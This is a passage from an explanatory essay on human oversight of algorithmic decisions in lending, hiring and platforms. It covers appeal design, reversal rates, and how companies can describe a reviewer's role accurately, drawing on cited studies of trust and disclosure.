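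People nevertheless seem to prefer involving a human earlier. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a conference poster by Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023), reports a study in which 295 people imagined applying for a bank loan. They preferred a person to oversee the decision before they received it rather than review it on appeal. The researchers then told some of another 974 participants that a person's revision could go against them, especially if the initial decision had been favourable. This made appeals more attractive, though the reported effect is small. Preferring earlier oversight may be reasonable, because appeals take time and effort, and some people who would win one never try.

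A company has to decide who hears an appeal, what evidence the reviewer considers and how quickly the applicant gets an answer. The choice of reviewer may matter less to applicants than companies expect. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study led by Lyons in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to the reviewer's identity. A bank may therefore serve applicants better by answering quickly than by promising a senior reviewer who takes six weeks.

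People still generally prefer human reviewers. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that a person seems easier to influence than an algorithm. The study found that the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. New facts should influence a reviewer, but confidence, charm or a well-written letter may also do so. The company should therefore check whether articulate applicants win more often than others with equally good cases. It should also avoid giving the appeal to the officer who made the original decision, because he would have to admit his own mistake to reverse it.

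*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses public submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. Most of the proposals treated these decisions like human ones, although existing appeal processes were built to catch human errors and biases. The paper asks whether the reviewer should be able to rely on the information the algorithm used. A reviewer who sees only that information will probably repeat the algorithm's mistake, but one who can't see it at all may not discover that a record was wrong. It seems best to give the reviewer the applicant's statement and the original documents first, then the data that went into the model, and the score last.

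Whether a person should review a decision, and who that should be, also depends on what the applicant is complaining about. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an appeal, in which someone argues that the decision was wrong, from recourse, in which she changes the facts behind it. If our applicant pays off an old debt, or proves that it was never hers, the bank can rerun the model within seconds without a reviewer. If she says that unemployment explains her missed payments, a person should consider her explanation. If she objects to the bank using employment gaps at all, her complaint should go to whoever sets the criteria, because a loan officer can't settle it.

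Many applicants will need help to make any of these arguments. Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees wanted to talk to someone who could help them make sense of the decision, and to have support from the organisation and from other people in the same position. They also wanted to know who was responsible, and a web form with a 500-character box provides none of these things.

How quickly an appeal should be reviewed depends on what the person loses while she waits. A driver who can't work until a platform restores his account loses income every day, so two weeks is a long time. The platform could let him keep working during the review unless there is a serious danger to passengers. A job applicant may lose the position to someone else before anyone reads her appeal. An employer that takes appeals seriously has to hear them before it fills the vacancy, or keep a place on the shortlist open.

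Even a good appeal process may not make up for a decision process that people distrust. In their experiment on loans, Yurrita and colleagues found that participants could rate the applicant's voice and influence over the result poorly even when the bank allowed appeals. They also cite an earlier study in which none of the appeal designs tested made people consider the decision fairer. In their later work on holiday rentals, they suggest that if people already doubt the decision-maker's ability, an organisation may do better to change who decides than to improve its appeals.

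### Choosing a person from the start

An opt-out lets an applicant ask for a person without waiting to be rejected, but she has to choose before she knows whether she needs one. Someone with an ordinary employment history probably won't bother. Our loan applicant has a good reason to ask, because she knows her missed payments look bad without an explanation. People who opt out will therefore often have unusual files, so the company should assign experienced staff to them and allow more time per case. It also mustn't treat opting out as a warning sign, or applicants will learn to avoid it.

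When an applicant opts out of evaluation by the model, the officer should use the documents and the applicant's own account, without the model's score. Otherwise the applicant gets much the same evaluation she tried to avoid. If the officer takes three weeks and the model takes three seconds, an applicant who needs a car by Monday can't realistically opt out. Human officers make mistakes too, so the company should measure their error rate and tell applicants if an officer is more likely than the model to reject them wrongly.

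### What reversal rates reveal

A company that hears appeals can count how many decisions it reverses, but the figure is easy to misread. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes software that helps judge appeals on an e-commerce platform. In 19 of the 27 appeals in its test data, or 70%, the reviewer overturned the original decision. This figure doesn't measure how often the platform reverses its decisions, because it comes from a small set of test cases. Even if those cases had been a random sample of all appeals, the margin of error would have been about 17 percentage points either way.

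The same cases suggest that a proper review takes work. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps when they overturned a decision and 2.0 when they didn't. If a platform gave its reviewers time for only two steps, they might well reject appeals that deserved to succeed. But the difference could also exist because reviewers stop early when an appeal is obviously hopeless, or because the platform demands more evidence for a reversal.

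A platform can't use its reversal rate to estimate how many of its decisions are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose it closes 1,000 sellers' accounts, 50 sellers appeal, and it restores 35 accounts. It has reversed 70% of the appealed closures but only 3.5% of all closures. If everyone with a good case appealed, about 3.5% of the closures were wrong. If the sellers who didn't appeal were just as likely to have a good case, about 70% were wrong. The true share is probably in between, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but some of them will have given up, missed the deadline or never understood why they lost their accounts.

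A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. The original decisions may have been good, or the reviewers may have confirmed them without examining the cases. To find out, the platform could take 100 closures that nobody appealed, mix them with real appeals, and have experienced reviewers investigate them all equally thoroughly. If 20 of the 100 were wrong, the platform should expect about 170 more wrongly closed accounts among the other 850 sellers who didn't appeal, and look for them without waiting for an appeal.

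## How to tell people what the human did

A rejected applicant needs to know what the company has already considered to judge whether an appeal is worth making. Legally required notices mostly describe the software, so companies have to decide for themselves how to describe what their staff did.

### What to say and when

A useful disclosure answers five questions:

- Which step did a person take, such as checking the data, making the decision or hearing an appeal?
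- Did he form his own view before or after he saw the software's score?
- What did he look at?
- Could he have changed the result?
- How can the applicant reach someone who still can?

Our loan applicant probably most needs to know what the officer looked at. If he saw only her credit report, her explanation for the missed payments would be new to him. If he had already read her explanation and refused the loan anyway, she needs a different argument.

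A company can't answer all five questions at once, because some of the answers don't exist until someone has decided.

| When | What to tell the person | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | What the software will do, which cases a person will judge, what information both will use, and how to ask for a person instead | Add missing information or opt out |
| With the decision | What a person did in her case, the main reason for the result, and how to appeal | Spot a mistake and decide whether to appeal |
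| After an appeal | Whether the reviewer took part in the first decision, what new evidence he considered, and what he changed | Judge whether anyone considered her argument |

Before the evaluation, the company can only describe its plans. "A loan officer will read your application" becomes false if applications double and officers have time for only half of them. A bank that sends officers only its doubtful cases should say so from the start. Telling applicants in advance that an AI will assess them can also change the evaluation, because they then present themselves as more analytical.

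### Three versions of one letter

Suppose the bank refuses our applicant's car loan. A loan officer read her application form and credit report, and recorded his own view before he saw the model's score. The model recommended refusal, and the officer made the final decision. He didn't call her, and nothing in her file explained the missed payments.

All three versions of the letter begin the same way: "We cannot approve your application for a car loan of $12,000. The main reason is that you missed three credit-card payments." They differ only in what comes next.

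*Silent about the decider:*

> If you have any questions, please call customer services.

*Vague about the human:*

> We use AI to assess applications. Our AI is overseen by humans. If you have any questions, please call customer services.

*An exact account:*

> Our software scored your application and recommended that we refuse it. A loan officer read your application form and credit report, and recorded a view before seeing the score. The officer then made the decision and could have approved the loan. Nobody spoke to you, and your file contained no explanation of the missed payments. To explain them, you can call our appeals team by 30 November. A different officer will consider your explanation and can approve the loan.

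If the letter doesn't mention who or what made the decision, the applicant may assume that a person did, as customers did in one of the experiments by Yalcin and colleagues. She would be right in this case, but only by luck, because a bank that let a model decide alone could send the same letter and leave its applicants wrongly believing that a person had decided.

The vague letter could mean that an officer read her file, that someone checks one file in ten, or that a manager looks at approval rates once a month. If she takes it to mean that someone checked her application, a bank with only a dashboard has misled her without writing anything untrue. This bank paid an officer to make the decision, but its letter describes only the kind of oversight that customers give no credit for.

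She learns from the exact letter that nobody knew about her unemployment, so she has a good reason to appeal. She may not feel better about the refusal, and she now has a particular officer to blame. But the bank might discover that it is turning away a good borrower.

An exact account can also be unflattering. If no one read her file, the letter should say, "Our software made this decision. No employee read your application." If the bank would be embarrassed to send this, it should change how it makes the decision rather than reword the letter.

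The same three choices exist for a performance review. Suppose the software gives our saleswoman two out of five, and her manager raises the rating to four. If the company tells her only that she got a four, she will probably assume her manager chose it, and won't find out that the software had rated her lower. If the company adds that "humans oversee our AI-assisted ratings", she still won't know whether anyone noticed the three months she spent on training.

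An exact account might read: "The software proposed a rating of two because your sales fell by a fifth. Your manager spoke to the two colleagues you trained and changed the rating to four." The employee learns that the training counted, which might persuade her to do it again. She also learns that next year's rating could depend on her manager noticing such work, so she should keep a record of it.

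### Checking that the account is true

Every statement about a person's role in a decision should match a record of what that person did in that case. A policy document isn't enough, as Uber found in an Amsterdam court case.

| Sentence in the letter | Record that the bank needs |
|---|---|
| "A loan officer read your application form and credit report." | The officer opened both documents for long enough to read them and wrote a reason that refers to them |
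| "The officer recorded a view before seeing the score." | The time of the officer's note is earlier than the time the score appeared on his screen |
| "The officer could have approved the loan." | He had permission to approve a loan of this size without another signature |
| "A different officer will consider your appeal." | The appeal file shows another officer's name and his notes on the new evidence |

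The bank should describe actions and leave out states of mind, because it can check whether an officer phoned an applicant but not whether he "carefully considered" her circumstances. Building each letter from the case record is also safer than letting staff choose from standard paragraphs. If the record doesn't show that an officer opened the file, the system shouldn't be able to insert the sentence that says he read it.

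An auditor can then compare a random sample of letters with the records. If she checks 200 letters and finds no false statements, up to about 1.5% of all the letters could still contain one, which is as many as 150 letters for a bank that sends 10,000.

A letter can pass this check and still mislead. "Our officers can change any decision" may be true even if nobody at the bank opened the applicant's file. The bank should therefore also ask some recipients whether they think a person read their application before the decision, and compare their answers with the records. If 140 of 200 recipients say yes but officers read only 20 of those 200 applications, the bank needs to rewrite the letter.

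### How people respond to the wording

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) offers some evidence on wording, although it concerns comments rather than decisions about people. Participants evaluated comments with different source labels. Their average trust in the commenter was 3.69 for a human label, 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for an AI label.

The gap between the mixed conditions suggests that people care whether the human or the AI seems to lead, much as they seem to care whether a human decides or only checks. A bank might therefore be tempted to write "our officer decides with the help of AI" even when the AI actually leads.

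Comments without a label got the lowest average, 2.83, but this is too close to the AI's score to say confidently that it was lower. People evidently trusted unlabeled comments less than those attributed to a human. This seems to conflict with customers' default assumption that a human made the decision, but people may just be more suspicious of anonymous comments than of letters from a bank.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. This seemed to be because people saw using AI as less legitimate. A bank that sends the exact letter may therefore look worse than a competitor that uses the same model and doesn't disclose it. Requiring all banks to disclose their use of AI would remove that disadvantage.

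Companies might hope to win back trust by explaining more about how the software works. In *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management*, Pomrehn and Wehner (2025) call this "algorithm transparency" and distinguish it from "process transparency", which means explaining what role the software played in the decision.

The study tested only algorithm transparency. Each of 354 German employees read one of 12 scenarios in which a manager or an algorithm assigned work, allocated training or evaluated performance. Half the scenarios gave more detail about the data behind the decision, such as speech rate, voice intensity and eye movements. Participants then rated, among other things, how well employees could show their abilities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

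The extra detail lowered this rating by 0.47 points when a manager decided but by only about 0.08 when an algorithm did, so neither giving nor omitting details made the algorithm much more acceptable. In performance evaluation with few details, the algorithm's rating was about 0.8 points lower than the manager's.

In Newman and colleagues' interview experiment, by contrast, details about the criteria made a human evaluator seem fairer. The kind of detail may explain the difference. An employee who learns that her manager analyses her eye movements has good reason to like the procedure less, however clearly it is explained.

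Pomrehn and Wehner write that earlier research found that people react well to process transparency, but one of the works they cite for this is a philosophical paper on AI in medicine. So it is uncertain how much an exact account of a manager's role would improve employees' reactions. The better reason to give one is that employees can use it to find mistakes.

### When a disclosed score changes behaviour

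Telling people their score can also make them behave more as the score predicts. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) tested this with an investment game. An investor has 10 units of money, worth 10 cents each, and can keep them or hand them to a borrower. If she hands them over, the researchers triple the amount, and the borrower can return any number of the 30 units, including none.

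The 566 participants all played the borrower. Some first learned that an algorithm or a group of human experts had predicted whether they would return more than 10 units. They said how much they would return under each possible prediction before they found out which one they had received. This let the researchers compare how the same person responded to a good prediction and a bad one.

| What the borrower knows | Average return, algorithm's prediction | Average return, experts' prediction |
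|---|---:|---:|
| Good prediction, and the investor saw it | 13.45 | 13.77 |
| Good prediction, but the investor didn't see it | 13.22 | 13.58 |
| Bad prediction, and the investor handed over the money anyway | 9.13 | 12.03 |
| Bad prediction, but the investor didn't see it | 10.45 | 10.74 |

Borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 units on average, so people generally moved towards the algorithm's prediction. The effect came mainly from wrong predictions. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate who was naturally inclined to return the money. When the algorithm wrongly predicted that such people wouldn't, and the investor knew the prediction, they returned 31% less than similar people who got no prediction. Those who seemed disinclined to repay returned 32% more when the algorithm wrongly predicted that they would. The survey question is a rough guide, though,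 because among borrowers without a prediction it correctly identified who would return more than 10 units only 63% of the time.

The result most relevant to human review is that borrowers returned less if they knew that an investor had seen an algorithm's bad prediction about them and trusted them anyway. They seem to have concluded that she didn't expect much from them. When she overrode human experts instead, borrowers returned nearly as much as they did without any prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw this as kinder because they thought the investor had more faith in the experts than in the algorithm.

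A bank might therefore do some harm by writing "our model recommended refusal, but an officer approved your loan". The harm would probably be much smaller than in the game, where borrowers held only $3 and could keep it all without consequences, because a real borrower signs a contract and can damage her credit record. Employees often have more freedom than borrowers to change their behaviour, so a prediction that the saleswoman will perform poorly could do more damage than a low credit score.

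The bank could reduce the risk by explaining why the officer disagreed: "The officer approved your loan because you have earned a steady income for two years, and expects you to make every payment on time." The borrower might then be less likely to think that nobody expects her to repay, although Bauer and Gill didn't test such an explanation.

Hiding the scores would avoid the effect but also make wrong scores harder to challenge. It seems better to give people their score, the reasons for it and a way to correct it. The company should also be careful when it tests its model afterwards, because some people may change their behaviour to match its predictions. In the game, this made the algorithm's predictions 19.4% more accurate when borrowers knew that the investor had seen them.

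### Showing people the work

Ryan Buell and colleagues have studied what happens when customers can see the work that goes into a service. The five experiments in *The Labor Illusion* (2011) used simulated travel and dating websites. When a website signalled that it was working on their request, people sometimes preferred waiting for results to getting the same results immediately.

*Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (2017) studied food service settings where customers and kitchen staff could see each other. This contributed to a 22.2% increase in customer-reported quality and cut throughput times, a measure of how long orders took, by 19.2%. In laboratory experiments, customers who saw the work thought employees had put in more effort and appreciated them more. Employees who could see customers felt more appreciated.

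Applicants usually don't see an officer's work, so the bank may lose some goodwill by not describing it. Two specific facts, such as which documents the officer read and when he called the applicant, would probably convey his effort better than a general promise of "personal attention". But the website experiments show that people's appreciation depends little on whether the effort improves the result. A bank could delay an instant decision by two days, send a message saying "we are working on your application", and perhaps seem more thorough, but the message would be a lie if nobody was working on it.

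The kitchen study also raises the possibility that reviewers work better when they can see whom their work is for. In lending or hiring, however, a photo or name can invite prejudice. A company could show reviewers an applicant's own account of her circumstances but not her face.

### Deciders in name only

False visibility is often based on something a real employee did. The manager who approved 200 dismissals in an hour did approve them, so an employer might write to each person that "your manager made this decision". Few employers would want to send an exact account of the same event: "Your manager approved the software's recommendations for 200 employees in one hour. He did not read your file or speak to you."

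Other companies give the software itself a human name and face. They have commercial reasons to do so, since a cartoon character costs far less than a loan officer, is available at night, and in the country club experiment produced about as much goodwill as an employee did. Some applicants may also find a friendly character easier to deal with than a form.

The objection to giving an AI system a name and a face is that an applicant who deals with "Sam" may believe that Sam understood her explanation, can make an exception and will take responsibility for a mistake. If she thinks Sam is a person, she may also see no reason to ask for human review. A company can avoid the most serious deception by introducing the system as "Sam, our automated assistant" and stating in the decision letter whether an employee took part. It should then test whether customers like Sam as much when they know that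 Sam is automated.

Disclosure doesn't solve every problem with human features. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people did a short video interview for an imaginary customer support job with a photorealistic avatar, which was Black or white and male or female. All participants knew that it was an AI. Afterwards, the avatar rejected everyone with the same recorded message.

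Before the rejection, participants trusted the avatar about equally whether or not it shared their race or gender, with averages around 5.5 out of 7. After the rejection, those who had faced an avatar of another race were more likely to think that their ethnicity had affected how the interviewer treated them (2.19 compared with 1.82 out of 5). Both averages are low. Each combination of race and sex had only one avatar, so the particular faces may have influenced the results.

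The avatar's race couldn't have affected the decision, because the researchers had fixed the outcome in advance. But adding a face gave some participants a reason to suspect human prejudice, even though no human had judged them. The avatar's friendly manner also misled one participant, who wrote that "the interviewer told me my answers were good" and was surprised by the rejection. An employer that uses such an avatar should make sure that its polite remarks don't sound like an assessment.

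Lau and colleagues suggest letting applicants choose from several avatars, including more neutral ones. Their experiment had no version without a face, so it can't show whether applicants would be better off with plain text.

False claims about human involvement could also get a company into legal trouble. In September 2024, the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, announced action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The privacy group EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven Deceptive and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) reports that the agency alleged DoNotPay hadn't tested whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer and hadn't hired any lawyers.

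DoNotPay claimed that software could replace a human expert, so the case is not a direct precedent for a bank that falsely writes "our loan officer reviewed your application." But customers rely on both kinds of claim and can't easily check either, so a bank shouldn't assume that regulators would treat them very differently. In the EU, a bank that falsely said an officer made the decision would also violate the GDPR's requirement to tell applicants that a decision was automated.

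### What disclosure costs

An exact account that names the reviewer can put that person at risk. A customer who was denied a loan, or a driver who lost his income, may look up the reviewer online or wait outside the office. The risk is greater when a company closes someone's account for suspected fraud. A name can also lead rejected people to speculate about the reviewer's ethnicity or gender, much as participants did with the avatars.

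A loan applicant rarely needs to know the loan officer's name. "A loan officer in our Leeds office" and a case number are enough if the bank's records identify the officer and someone with authority answers the phone. An employee usually knows who her manager is, so naming him in her performance review adds little risk. The bank could let loan officers choose whether to sign approval letters, since an approved applicant is more likely to thank the officer than to threaten them.

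Some notices also go unread. A description of human review on page nine of a privacy policy won't help an applicant who has just been refused, so the most important facts belong in the letter itself. The exact letter above is already more than twice as long as the vague one, and most applicants might stop reading if it also explained the bank's training, audits and data sources. If there is room for only two facts, the bank should probably say whether a person judged this case and how to get someone to look at it again. The rest can go on a linked page.

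The account also has to stay true. Suppose the bank tells all its applicants that an officer reads every file, and a journalist finds that officers spend an average of ten seconds on each. Even applicants whose officers read their files carefully would doubt it, because they received the same letter as everyone else. Critics could also use the thousands of letters as evidence that the bank made a false claim.

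When a bank discovers such an error, it should correct the letters as well as the process. It can search its records for the applicants whose files no officer read, tell them what happened, and offer those it rejected a new review. The bank will lose some trust, but an applicant may have decided not to appeal because she believed a person had already considered her case.
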